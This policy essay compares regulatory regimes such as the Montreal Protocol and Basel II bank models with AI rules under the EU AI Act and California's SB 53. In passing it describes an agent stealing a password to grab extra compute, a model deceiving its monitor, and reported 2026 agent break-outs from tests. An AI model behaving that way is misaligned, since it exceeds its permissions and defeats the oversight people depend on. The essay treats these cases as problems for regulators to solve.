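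Bennear's estimate was also about 30%, but Sabel and colleagues stress that the effect lasted only six years after a state adopted its law. Factories had to plan, but they did not have to carry out the plans and report whether they had worked. Nobody made a factory with poor results compare its methods with those of a better performer, or set a harder goal once it had made the first savings. Sabel and colleagues conclude that planning alone did not start a self-sustaining cycle of improvement.

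Factories may have run out of cheap improvements, in which case a duty to report results would not have helped much by itself. They would have needed better methods from other factories or a stronger reason to pay for expensive improvements. The law still lowered releases for six years, though it required little more than a plan. Supporters of similar planning rules for AI can reasonably expect an early improvement, but they would need something else to sustain it.

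### Food safety pilots that spread slowly

American food regulators had a method, hazard analysis, that worked in trials but took years to extend. Under this method, a food company looks for the points where dangerous bacteria could enter or survive, and controls each of them. A cooked ham producer, for example, might decide that the oven is one such point. It would then set a minimum temperature for the centre of the meat, record the temperature of every batch and hold back any batch that falls short.

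The US Department of Agriculture piloted the method in slaughterhouses in the mid-1990s. After an outbreak of illness from leafy vegetables, California wholesalers began in 2006 to require growers to use it under their contracts, and state inspectors enforced the requirement. Congress extended the method to many more foods in 2010. The European Union had introduced similar requirements in the early 2000s, after mad cow disease.

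Progress in the United States was still uneven. Sabel and colleagues blame federal slaughterhouse inspectors who were slow to adjust and companies that stalled. In 2013 GAO found that the department had still not thoroughly evaluated a set of inspection pilots it had announced in 1997, so officials had no sound basis for extending or ending them. The Californian scheme moved faster because growers had to comply to keep their customers, who feared another outbreak.

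### What an AI company would have to do

Suppose an agent at Alder, the developer from the earlier examples, finds an engineer's password in a file and uses it to take more computing power than its task allows. Under a planning law like the one in Massachusetts, Alder would have to write a plan for keeping passwords away from agents. A regulator like Norway's might order it to correct the weakness within a month. Alder could satisfy the order by deleting the file and adding a training course, but the next agent might find a password somewhere else.

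The experience of these industries supports a longer list of duties:

1. Alder traces the cause back to decisions made before the agent started work, such as who gave it access to the file.
2. It sends a description to Birch and Cedar, which must check their own systems and report what they found.
3. An outsider tries to repeat the incident after Alder has fixed the fault, and again when Alder introduces a new model or reorganises its systems.
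4. The regulator decides by a fixed date whether to make a successful fix compulsory for everyone, and adds a new measure if the old ones missed the problem.

The leak projects are the best evidence for tracing causes, and the well survey is the best evidence for comparing companies. The evidence for repeated checks is less direct, because it comes mostly from cases where nobody checked. But repeated checks may matter more for AI than for oil. Statoil's merger undid some of its reforms within three years, and AI developers replace their models much faster than that. A safety case that Alder updated every five years would describe a model it had long since retired. Alder would also be tempted to reuse one model's safety evidence for the next, as oil companies do with old risk assessments.

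Norwegian safety representatives have the right to stop dangerous work without paying for the delay, and Alder's engineers could have the same right. An engineer who saw an agent using a stolen password could then end the run at once and explain afterwards. The right would be less useful at night, when agents may work with nobody watching.

The regulator would also have to limit how many orders it issues. If it sent Alder 40 orders after one incident, Alder might respond as Statoil did, with a rush of contradictory measures. The regulator would probably learn more by choosing the three or four most serious weaknesses and returning to test them.

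An AI regulator would also struggle to build an index like Norway's. Engineers can estimate how many people a gas leak might kill because they have studied earlier fires and explosions, but nobody has comparable figures for the harm an agent might cause by stealing a password. The regulator could still publish a separate rate for each kind of incident and name the companies. Agents take so many actions that even a single developer might have enough near misses to compare with other developers', provided they all count them the same way.

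## Can a threat make firms disclose what regulators cannot check? Ozone and banking

Even a careful count of near misses would include only those that developers report. If an agent at Alder steals a password and an engineer deletes the log, the regulator may never hear of it. Experimentalists hope that the threat of a penalty default would persuade Alder to report the theft. Such a threat helped protect the ozone layer. But when regulators let large banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed, the banks understated their risks, even though supervisors had to approve each model.

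### How much a threat has to cost

Suppose Alder would lose $100 million by disclosing a serious weakness in its safeguards, mostly because it would have to delay a model. The law could fine Alder for concealment, but somebody would first have to prove that Alder had hidden something. Alder will disclose only if

p × F > D

where p is the chance of proof, F is the fine and D is the cost of disclosure. If p is 5%, the fine must exceed $2 billion.

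Under a penalty default, the agency doesn't have to prove concealment. Alder must submit a safety report before it lets the model work unsupervised, and if the agency finds the report inadequate, a restriction that costs Alder $300 million takes effect. A report that leaves out the weakness is inadequate, but the agency may not notice. Alder will disclose only if

q × R > D

where q is the share of inadequate reports that the agency rejects and R is the cost of the restriction. The agency must therefore reject more than a third of them. It is easier to notice that a report leaves an obvious question unanswered than to prove that somebody hid the answer, so the agency needs to know less than it would to impose a fine. It still needs to know something.

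The agency can't solve this by rejecting more reports indiscriminately. If it wrongly rejects a share r of the adequate reports, an honest developer also risks the restriction, and the condition becomes (q − r) × R > D. An agency that rejects half of all reports at random gives Alder no reason to be honest, however much the restriction costs.

A harsher restriction does help an agency that can sometimes tell good reports from bad ones. If the restriction costs $1 billion, q needs to exceed r by only 10 percentage points. But officials may be reluctant to impose one so costly, as American nuclear regulators were when they let the Davis-Besse plant keep running. If Alder sees only a 50% chance that they would impose it, the necessary gap doubles to 20 points.

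In Barbera and Sabel's *Fixing the Climate* (2023), an interview about Sabel's book of that name, Sabel compares the penalty default to a family court judge's offer to a divorcing couple. The couple can share the information needed for a workable settlement, or accept one from the judge that would badly disrupt both households. The threat works partly because each spouse knows a lot about the other's finances and can object to a false account. An AI agency would have the same check only if someone else knew enough to contradict Alder.

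Sabel expects rival firms to provide some of that help. As long as every carmaker tells the regulator that a cleaner engine is impossible, none of them has to risk building one. If the regulator threatens a demanding standard and offers to adjust it as evidence comes in, each firm has a reason to talk before its rivals persuade the regulator to favor their technology. Sabel's main example is the California Air Resources Board, which set demanding emission targets in consultation with the car industry and tightened them as the technology improved.

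Annicchiarico, Baratta and colleagues (2023) asked Sabel in *Fixing the Climate with Experimentalist Governance?* whether slower firms might band together to keep standards low. Sabel replied that they already do through trade associations, so experimentalism would hardly make matters worse. That is probably right, but a regulator would still have to break up the alliance. One such alliance gave way during the effort to protect the ozone layer.

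### Deadlines and trade restrictions for ozone

In the 1970s scientists found that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy the ozone that shields living things from ultraviolet radiation. Manufacturers used these chemicals in aerosols, refrigerators and cleaning solvents. *New Modes of Pluralist Global Governance* (de Búrca, Keohane and Sabel, 2013) describes how the industry at first behaved as sceptics would expect. The American company DuPont led an alliance of producers and users that tried to limit or block further controls. In 1981 DuPont stopped developing promising substitutes because they would not be profitable under the conditions of the time. Even ICI, an expert British competitor, wrongly suspected that American firms had already finished their substitutes and wanted an international ban in order to profit from them.

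The alliance changed its position and accepted a limit on the growth of CFC emissions after the scientific evidence grew stronger and a senior DuPont manager revealed that the company had abandoned its research. Meanwhile, other countries faced the possibility that the United States would restrict trade in these chemicals on its own. De Búrca and colleagues regard this threat as the penalty default that brought hesitant governments to negotiate.

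Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries agreed to cut the most widely used of these substances by half from 1986 levels by 1998. They had to report what they produced, imported and exported each year, and restrict trade with countries that stayed outside. They would reconsider the controls every four years with advice from expert panels. Poorer countries had more time to comply and received money for their extra costs from a fund that rich countries financed.

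Committees for particular uses, such as solvents and fire extinguishers, judged which substitutes worked and how quickly firms could adopt them. Their formal members came from regulators, standards bodies and the industries that used the chemicals. Producers joined the investigations but could not be formal members, a rule meant to reduce the risk of capture. An electronics company wanted clean circuit boards and, unlike a producer, had little reason to care whose chemical cleaned them.

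The International Labour Organization shows why membership matters. Its leaders tried to introduce reforms with many experimentalist features, but employers' associations and trade unions could veto new policies, and the reforms failed.

A government could ask for an exemption if one of its industries had an essential use for a chemical and no substitute. If a committee refused, it had to give detailed reasons and explain how to meet the requirement. The phase-out went ahead unless someone made a convincing case for delay, so a firm that wanted more time had to explain what it had tried. For asthma inhalers, which used CFCs to propel the medicine, the committee consulted doctors, drug companies and device makers country by country. Once firms had invented safe alternatives, the committee warned the industry that a ban on the old inhalers was coming.

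Experts had expected to find substitutes for only about half of the products that threatened the ozone layer. The committees did much better, even in solvents and firefighting, where observers had least expected it. The solvents committee found that AT&T and a small firm had developed a cleaner for circuit boards from terpenes, chemicals that the large producers had ignored. On a visit, its experts also saw a German machine that soldered in a controlled atmosphere and left much less to clean. Several companies agreed to buy the machine and exchanged reports on how to improve it. Specialists in firefighting found that crews could test their equipment without releasing the gas inside. Countries later phased out nearly all the substances the Protocol controls.

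The trade restrictions also influenced reluctant countries. China had recently invested in factories to make the chemicals, and its officials disagreed about joining the agreement. According to Sabel, the decisive argument was that China could not export refrigerators to rich countries unless it joined.

Even so, the threat did not make everyone honest. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. They detected the rise by measuring the air, without relying on reports from factories or governments.

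### Was ozone an easy case?

Sabel and David Victor of the University of California San Diego presented the Protocol as a model for climate policy in a Boston Review essay. The political theorist Alyssa Battistoni objected in the same magazine that only a few manufacturers made CFCs, and that cleaner chemicals were more profitable for the largest of them. She thinks the producers' profits were "the real story" and that Sabel and Victor mentioned them only in passing. CFC production was worth about $2.2 billion in 1987, while the oil and gas industry had revenue of about $2.5 trillion in 2019. An oil company that gave up fossil fuels would also lose its main product.

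Sabel and Victor acknowledged that DuPont made most of its money from other chemicals, so damage to the ozone layer threatened a brand worth far more than its CFC business. In their reply, they argued that firms' interests can change while regulation is under way. Most carmakers opposed moving away from fossil fuels until about 2010, but by 2020 many were competing to build electric cars. Regulation had encouraged the new technology, investment had followed, and political power had shifted with it. Sabel and Victor therefore saw no need to defeat the opponents of change before starting to solve the problem.

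The carmakers' example supports the view that interests are not fixed. But California had spent decades arguing with the car companies, so the example doesn't show that a regulator can change those interests quickly. It also doesn't show what happens when no profitable alternative appears.

Frontier AI resembles both the CFC and oil industries. A handful of large companies produce it, as with CFCs, but OpenAI and Anthropic depend on their models much as oil companies depend on oil. Google and Meta are closer to DuPont because they still earn most of their money from advertising, and an AI disaster could damage businesses worth more to them than their models.

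Cedar would be in a position like DuPont's if it invented a reliable monitor for AI agents. It would gain from a rule requiring every developer to have one, because its rivals would have to buy Cedar's monitor or develop their own. Cedar has no such reason to reveal that its own model can deceive the monitor. A threat may therefore be better at getting firms to share solutions than at getting them to admit problems, which is what the bank regulators were asking for.

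### Banks that calculated their own capital

A bank's capital is the money its owners stand to lose before its depositors do. Regulators require a minimum amount so that the bank can survive when borrowers fail to repay. The first Basel agreement, which bank supervisors from leading economies reached in 1988, sorted loans into a few broad groups. An ordinary unsecured loan of €100 to a company required €8 of capital whether the company was sound or struggling. Banks could therefore earn more by lending to riskier companies without holding more capital.

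Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks with good enough systems estimate the risk of each loan themselves. The most important estimate was the probability that the borrower would default within a year. With standard values for everything else, a bank had to hold €5.19 of capital for every €100 lent if that probability was 0.38%, and €6.09 if it was 0.54%. Regulators hoped to make capital match risk more closely by using what the banks knew about their customers.

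Supervisors examined a bank's model before approving it, and the bank had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years. After approval, the bank had to check the model every year and adjust it if the estimates didn't fit actual defaults. But many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, and supervisors lacked the resources to examine them all at once.

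*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) used that delay to test whether the new rules changed what banks reported. Of the 1,603 German banks in the data, 45 applied to use their own models, and these 45 made about half of the loans. Each moved its loans to the new system in stages as supervisors approved its models. It also reported default estimates for the loans still waiting to move, but those estimates did not affect its capital requirements.

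Suppose a brewery borrows from two of these banks, and only the first has approval for the model that covers the loan. Both banks estimate the chance that the brewery will default within a year, so if the first reports 0.30% and the second 0.40%, the brewery's own condition can't explain the difference. The researchers could also allow for the first bank being more optimistic in general, because each bank had some loans covered by approved models and some that weren't.

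For the same company in the same year, banks' estimates of default probability were 22% to 29% lower when the estimates determined how much capital the bank needed. Among the loans that looked safest, banks had reported an average default probability of 0.06%, but 0.53% of the borrowers defaulted. If the banks had used actual default rates for the unsecured part of all the loans under the new system, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, or 76% more.

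Banks seem to have understated risk partly on purpose. They charged higher interest on the loans for which they reported lower risk, which suggests that they knew the loans were riskier than they reported, although the researchers had interest rates for only a small part of the sample. Banks with little capital to spare reported lower risks than better-capitalised banks did for the same borrowers. The errors were also largest for apparently safe loans, where a small change in the estimate saved the most capital.

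Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud. The problem was worse among loans made after the reform. Estimates for existing loans did not suddenly drop when those loans moved to the new system; supervisors might have noticed such a drop. A loan officer who hears that a company is about to lose its best customer can leave this out of the model without entering a false number. The approved model then works less well because the bank has a reason to give it favorable information.

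The rules also favoured the largest banks, which could afford the models. These banks increased their lending by about 9% relative to banks that kept the standard formula. Some of that lending may have been useful, and the study did not weigh its benefits against the weaker protection.

### JPMorgan changes its measure of risk

JPMorgan Chase's trading losses in 2012 show what can happen when a firm changes a measure just as it becomes inconvenient. One of the bank's offices had built up a huge position in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay. In January 2012 the office exceeded the bank's limit on its value at risk, an estimate of the most it could lose on all but the worst days.

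JPMorgan could have sold some of the position. Instead, it hurriedly adopted a new risk model after its analysts decided that the existing one overstated risk, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), as quoted by Common Dreams (2013). The new calculation also contained a spreadsheet error that lowered the risk estimate, as Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reports from the bank's own investigation. The bank eventually lost more than $6.2 billion. By April 2013 it was using at least its fourth model for the portfolio since the start of 2012, according to Better Markets' *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss* (2013).

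The bank's regulator already had some of the evidence. Mother Jones' *I Can't Keep This Going* (2013) recounts that the bank had sent the regulator reports showing hundreds of breaches of risk limits. Officials told senators they had focused on parts of the bank they considered riskier, and one agreed that the change of model should have been a red flag. In the earlier example's terms, q was low because nobody acted on the reports. An AI agency could make the same mistake if it had Alder's incident reports but no rule for what to do after the tenth.

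Regulators do penalise banks whose trading models prove too optimistic. Sizova (2021), in *Banks’ Next Top Model*, points out that every bank would otherwise report the lowest possible risk. In simplified form, the Basel II rule was:

capital = (3 + penalty) × reported risk

The penalty rose from 0 to 1 as a bank's losses exceeded its model's predictions more often. Suppose a bank's true risk figure is €100 million. If it reports that figure and receives no penalty, it needs €300 million of capital. If it reports €50 million and receives the largest penalty, it needs only €200 million. The penalty alone would therefore not give the bank enough reason to report honestly, though the supervisor can also order it to improve the model. In data from 19 banks in North America and Europe, Sizova found that the penalties did little to encourage better models and gave banks a reason to understate their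 risk.

Regulators have since limited how much banks can gain from their own models. Under the final version of Basel III, agreed in 2017, a bank's models can't reduce its total risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital it must hold, below 72.5% of what the standard formulas give. If those formulas require €8 billion of capital, the models can lower that to no less than about €5.8 billion. A supervisor can apply this floor without finding errors in individual models. But a bank above the floor can still gain by understating its risks, and one with unusually safe loans may have to hold more capital than it needs. Behn and colleagues support limiting banks' discretion, although in an earlier summary for the Cato Institute they doubted that Basel III's extra complexity would make banks safer.

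### Why ozone rules drew out information and bank rules did not

| | Montreal Protocol | Basel II internal models |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for speaking up | More time, influence over the rules or a market for a substitute | None for admitting higher risk, which meant more capital |
| Result of staying silent | The phase-out went ahead | The approved model stayed in use |
| People who could contradict the firm | Users, rival producers and scientists | Mainly the supervisor |
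| Time needed to expose an error | Often short, because engineers could test a substitute | Often years, because defaults are rare |

The banks did face something like a penalty default at first. Until a supervisor approved its model, a bank had to use the standard formula, which usually required more capital, so it had a good reason to build a model and submit it. After approval, the bank gained by making the model's estimates as low as it could without attracting attention. The regulator needed the threat to cover these later estimates too, but it covered only the approval of the model.

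Those estimates were hard to challenge because defaults are rare. Suppose a bank reports a 0.06% annual default probability for each of 200 loans, when the true probability is 0.53%. If the defaults are independent, there is about a 35% chance that no borrower will default in a year, so a supervisor looking at that bank alone would often see nothing wrong.

Germany's central bank already collected different banks' estimates for the same borrowers, and the researchers found the pattern by comparing them. Supervisors would have had a better chance of catching it if they had regularly asked why one bank rated a brewery so much safer than another did. This is a point in favour of peer review, as long as the banks did not all shade their estimates by a similar amount.

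### What a credible threat to an AI developer would look like

A restriction on how developers use new models internally would cover the systems that outsiders know least about. Alder could still use a new model before the agency accepted its safety report, but a person would have to approve each risky action. The delay could put Alder far behind in a race with Birch and Cedar, but the public would lose much less than if the agency shut down Alder's research. Officials would therefore be more likely to enforce the restriction than a shutdown.

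If firms stay silent, the restriction should remain in place, as the phase-out did under the Montreal Protocol. The agency should also be able to reimpose the restriction after approving a model, because the banks' incentives changed once they had approval.

The threat would work better if it were tied to events that are easy to recognise. An agency may struggle to tell whether Alder's explanation of a strange test result is sound, but it can much more easily tell that Alder missed a deadline, refused to let an evaluator choose which logs to read, or changed its definition of a near miss shortly before exceeding a limit. If any of these automatically restored the restriction, Alder would have less to gain from refusing to answer. If Alder changed a definition, the agency could also require it to report under both the old and new versions for six months. A rule like that would have made it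 harder for JPMorgan to bring its office back within the limit.

Alder could still comply with every procedure and submit a false but plausible report. Embedded evaluators would have to catch some such reports. The agency could measure how often its reviewers succeed by giving them old reports they have not seen. Suppose it removes a known failure from each of 30 reports and leaves another 30 complete. If the reviewers reject 18 of the altered reports and three of the complete ones, q is 60% and r is 10%. The difference of 50 points is well above the third that a $300 million restriction requires. If they reject only nine of the altered reports, the difference falls to 20 points, and the agency needs better reviewers or a costlier restriction.

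A government agency with legal power to restrict models is the obvious body to trigger the threat. Embedded evaluators could start a short restriction by certifying that a developer had refused them access, and the agency would decide within a few weeks whether to continue it. This role would put pressure on the evaluators, so the developer should not be able to end their contract in response. The developer could appeal to a court, but the restriction would have to stay in force during the appeal. Otherwise, Alder could use the delay to finish the work it wanted the model to do.

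Private organisations could make weaker threats. An insurer could refuse to cover a developer that hid incidents, and large customers could refuse to buy from it. Companies that rent out computing power could cut the developer off, but Google, Amazon and Microsoft all either build frontier models or own stakes in companies that do. None of these threats would much worry a developer that had plenty of money and its own data centres and wanted the model mainly for its own research.

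A threat against a country's leading developer is the hardest to make credible. The government may fear that a restriction will help a foreign rival, and the developer will certainly make that argument. The Montreal Protocol dealt with a similar fear by restricting trade with countries that did not join. Governments could likewise close their markets to developers that did not submit comparable safety reports. When Barbera asked whether penalty defaults work only if firms have nowhere else to go, Sabel replied that the markets left to firms that refuse are usually poor and slow-growing. That argument has some force for an AI company that wants customers in America and Europe, but much less for one that keeps its best model for internal use.

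## How far AI rules in Europe and the United States are experimentalist

The European Union's AI Act and laws in California and New York require the largest AI developers to write safety plans and report serious incidents. Six American companies have also promised the White House that they will hire outside safety auditors. All four arrangements let companies choose their own safety methods, and none requires them to defend those methods to their rivals. Only the EU can impose a penalty large enough to change a frontier developer's plans.

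| | EU AI Act and Code | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional goals | Yes, in a Code that can change | Each developer sets its own | Each developer sets its own | Control standards due in January 2027 |
| Company discretion | Wide | Very wide | Very wide | Very wide |
| Reporting with peer review | Detailed reporting, no peer review | Some reporting, no peer review | Reporting to a state office, no peer review | Outside auditors, no peer review announced |
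| Revision of the goals | Possible, with no date in the Act | Yearly advice on which companies to cover | Yearly reports by the state office | No process announced |
| Penalty default | Strong for released models, doubtful for tests | Weak | Weak | None |

### How the AI Act and its Code fit together

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models are broad. Under Article 53, every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which are in practice the most capable ones. Their providers must test them, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

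A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to meet these duties. Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, describes it as a way to avoid both precise rules that would soon be obsolete and vague ones that would leave companies guessing. Thirteen experts drafted the Code in eleven months, with comments from more than 1,000 participants, whereas Europe's standards bodies would have taken years to fill in the details. Prović works at the EU's AI Office but was writing in a personal capacity.

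A company can refuse to sign the Code, but it must then show in some other way that it complies with the Act, and Prović expects it to face closer scrutiny. If nobody had produced an adequate code by August 2025, Article 56 would have let the Commission write common rules itself. Companies that wanted a say in the rules therefore had a good reason to help finish the Code, much as experimentalists would hope.

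The Commission published the final text of the code on 10 July 2025. According to Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), signatories that fell short in the first year would not be treated as breaking the Act, and the AI Office would help them comply fully.

### What the safety chapter asks of a developer

Suppose Alder, the developer from the earlier examples, wants to sell a new model in Europe. The Code's safety and security chapter, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) sets out measure by measure, would take it through these steps:

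1. Alder writes a safety framework. This states when it will test the model, what levels of risk it distinguishes, and when it expects its models to pass the highest level reached so far. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy within five business days.
2. Alder lists the ways the model could cause large-scale harm and writes a scenario for each. It has to consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.
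3. It tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be. Some of the tests must be open-ended, so that they can reveal abilities nobody expected.
4. It decides whether the risks are acceptable by its own criteria, with a margin for error. If they are not, Alder has to add safeguards or hold the model back, and then assess it again.
5. It protects the model against misuse and theft.
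6. It sends the AI Office a report on the model, normally before release, and updates the report as the risks change.
7. After release, it watches how people use the model. It also gives enough independent evaluators free access to its most capable version, including a variant with few safeguards, unless an equally safe model is already available.
8. It reports serious incidents to the authorities, within two days if the model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure.

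Alder must also say who inside the company is responsible for these steps. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) divides the work into four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the owners, and checking that the whole system works. It includes a detailed checklist, which could help the AI Office compare companies. But a company could satisfy the checklist by appointing four people and giving them little power.

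The fourth step gives Alder the most discretion. Alder might decide that a model is too dangerous once it can break into a large bank unaided, while Birch sets the threshold at a small firm with poor security. Both could comply if they justified their choices. The AI Office would see both frameworks in full, so it could ask Alder why its threshold was so much higher. Birch's engineers could probably ask better questions, but the Code gives them no right to question Alder.

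The seventh step is stronger than most voluntary arrangements. Alder may not retaliate against evaluators who act in good faith, and must normally let them publish within 30 business days. But these rights mainly concern models already on the market, so they would not let anyone examine a model that Alder used only for its own research.

Under the Code, Alder must also review its framework at least once a year, and sooner if a serious incident or near miss suggests that the framework is inadequate. This is a good rule, meant to help companies learn from near misses, but Alder decides what its own near miss means and might not hear that Cedar had the same near miss a month earlier.

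### Signatories and the missing peer review

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with the Act, but it can describe its safety work in its own way, which makes that work harder to compare with other companies'.

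The signatories have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, where they can discuss how to apply the Code and how the technology is changing. It first met in January 2026. The taskforce could easily become a forum for peer review, but members don't have to bring their safety reports to it or explain their failures to one another.

European governments share their experience of AI regulation with each other, but developers, who know much more about frontier models, have no equivalent duty. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk 2026) reports that in November member states discussed their experience with regulatory sandboxes, market surveillance and prohibited uses of AI. That fits Ben Crum's reading of the Act as a way for governments to learn.

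Peer review is therefore the most important missing element in Europe. The AI Office could begin without a new law. It could remove the trade secrets from Alder's and Birch's reports, ask each company to comment on the other's method, and follow up with a formal request if either reply lacked substance.

Europe's method for revising its goals is also incomplete. Article 56 requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate reviews of the Code "as appropriate", but sets no date and doesn't specify what evidence should lead to a change. Prović wants a formal mechanism with a regular schedule. The threshold for systemic risk, which is based on the computing power used in training, needs attention. The drafters of the Code meant its strictest rules to cover 5 to 15 companies, but in mid-2025 the threshold covered about 33 models.

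The EU has already revised the Act itself through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). The regulation postponed the rules for most high-risk systems, such as hiring software, to December 2027, but left the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models on schedule. It also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or explicit images of people without their consent.

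In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser defend the general idea of changing AI rules as regulators learn more. They note that commentators also saw pressure from the Trump administration behind the European revision. The postponement of the high-risk rules is hard to count as learning, because the rules had not applied to anyone and had produced no results to learn from. Before a government relaxed a rule, experimentalists would want a review to show that the rule had failed or that some companies had found a better method.

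### What the AI Office has done with its powers

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists its main powers as demanding information, obtaining access to models to test them, ordering a company to reduce a risk, and imposing fines. In extreme cases, the Office can take a model off the market.

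These powers were needed in July, just before they took effect, when AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into Hugging Face. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) quotes Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, as complaining that the EU learned of this from a company's blog post.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, who represents AI providers, describes the office in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* as very cooperative until then, and sees the requests as a sign that it now expects companies to be ready. Some questions concerned safety. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and what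 they do with outsiders' safety recommendations (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The office also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

A company that ignores such a request receives a second one and can be fined if it still doesn't answer. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September a Commission spokesman told developers to "get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models.

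OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents about the summer's break-ins. The office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). By late November it was also asking how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since, and it wanted to know about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. These are good questions for a regulator that knows less than the companies, because to answer them each company must explain what it learned from its own failure.

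Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. So far, it has publicly confirmed using only the mildest of its main powers against them.

The EU's AI Act may not cover models that escape while a company is testing them. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers told Euronews that this puts such incidents out of reach (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). But Article 55 requires companies to assess risks that may come from a model's "development", as well as from its sale and use. The Commission could therefore argue that a company selling advanced models in Europe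 had to assess the danger of its own tests. If the courts reject that argument, the EU's strong penalties will not apply to some of the activities that outsiders know least about.

Staffing is another limit. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 people in July, including 38 in its safety team and 34 in the team for regulation and compliance. Together, those two teams had 72 people, slightly fewer than bank-style supervision of five developers would need, and they are responsible for far more than five companies. The Commission has asked for another 38 posts in the 2027 budget.

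The office also has outside help. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a panel of 60 independent experts and a confidential channel for whistleblowers. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains that firms that build products on someone else's model can complain too. Like the electronics companies on the ozone committees, these firms understand the product and lose money if the developer has misled them. But a model that Alder has never sold has no customers who could complain about it.

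Critics of the office mostly want it to be tougher. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, says enforcement of the Act is "not on the level" he would like. The Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, so three civil society groups have asked EU leaders in an open letter to have the EU develop ways to check those claims, for example about computing power and test results. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, wants the office to concentrate its small staff on the most capable models.

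Defenders can point out that the office has been enforcing the rules for only four months, and that dialogue is more useful than a quick fine when nobody is sure which safeguards are right. Prović expects the Code's reports and incident logs to provide the first detailed record of how frontier companies manage risk. That record could be very valuable, but only if somebody compares the reports.

### California's law makes promises enforceable

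Congress has passed no equivalent of the AI Act, so the closest American rules are state laws. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold.

Each of these companies must publish a framework that explains how the company assesses catastrophic risks, tests its safeguards, uses outside assessors and protects its models from theft. The company must follow the framework, review it every year, and publish any important change within 30 days, with its reasons. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if one of several listed dangers, such as a biological weapon or a model that evades its developer's control, could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than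 $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

The law requires a large developer to explain how it manages catastrophic risks from its internal use of models, including the risk that a model will get round its oversight. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it proposes. The office is better known for dealing with earthquakes and wildfires, so it may struggle to judge whether the summaries are careful.

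Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. But the definition of an incident is narrow. The theft of a model or loss of control over it counts only if it leads to death, injury or catastrophic harm. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

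The 2026 break-ins therefore probably fell outside the duty to report, since the companies' accounts mention no injuries. A regulator that wants to learn from near misses would need a much broader definition. Another obstacle is that the 15 days begin only when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that seldom reads its agents' logs will have little to report.

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. In the earlier example, Alder would lose $100 million by disclosing a serious weakness, so a single $1 million fine would not persuade it to disclose even if it was certain to be caught. It would take at least 100 violations for the fines to match that loss. In Europe, the largest fine Alder could face would be 3% of its turnover, or $600 million if its turnover was $20 billion. Alder would then have reason to disclose the weakness if it thought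 the chance of the maximum fine was above one in six.

Supporters value SB 53 because it turns voluntary safety policies into promises a state can enforce. Anthropic endorsed the bill for roughly this reason, although it would have preferred a federal law. Industry groups objected that different rules in each state would burden developers, and President Trump later issued an executive order intended to override state AI laws. Other critics thought the law required too little. An earlier draft would have mandated independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that provision.

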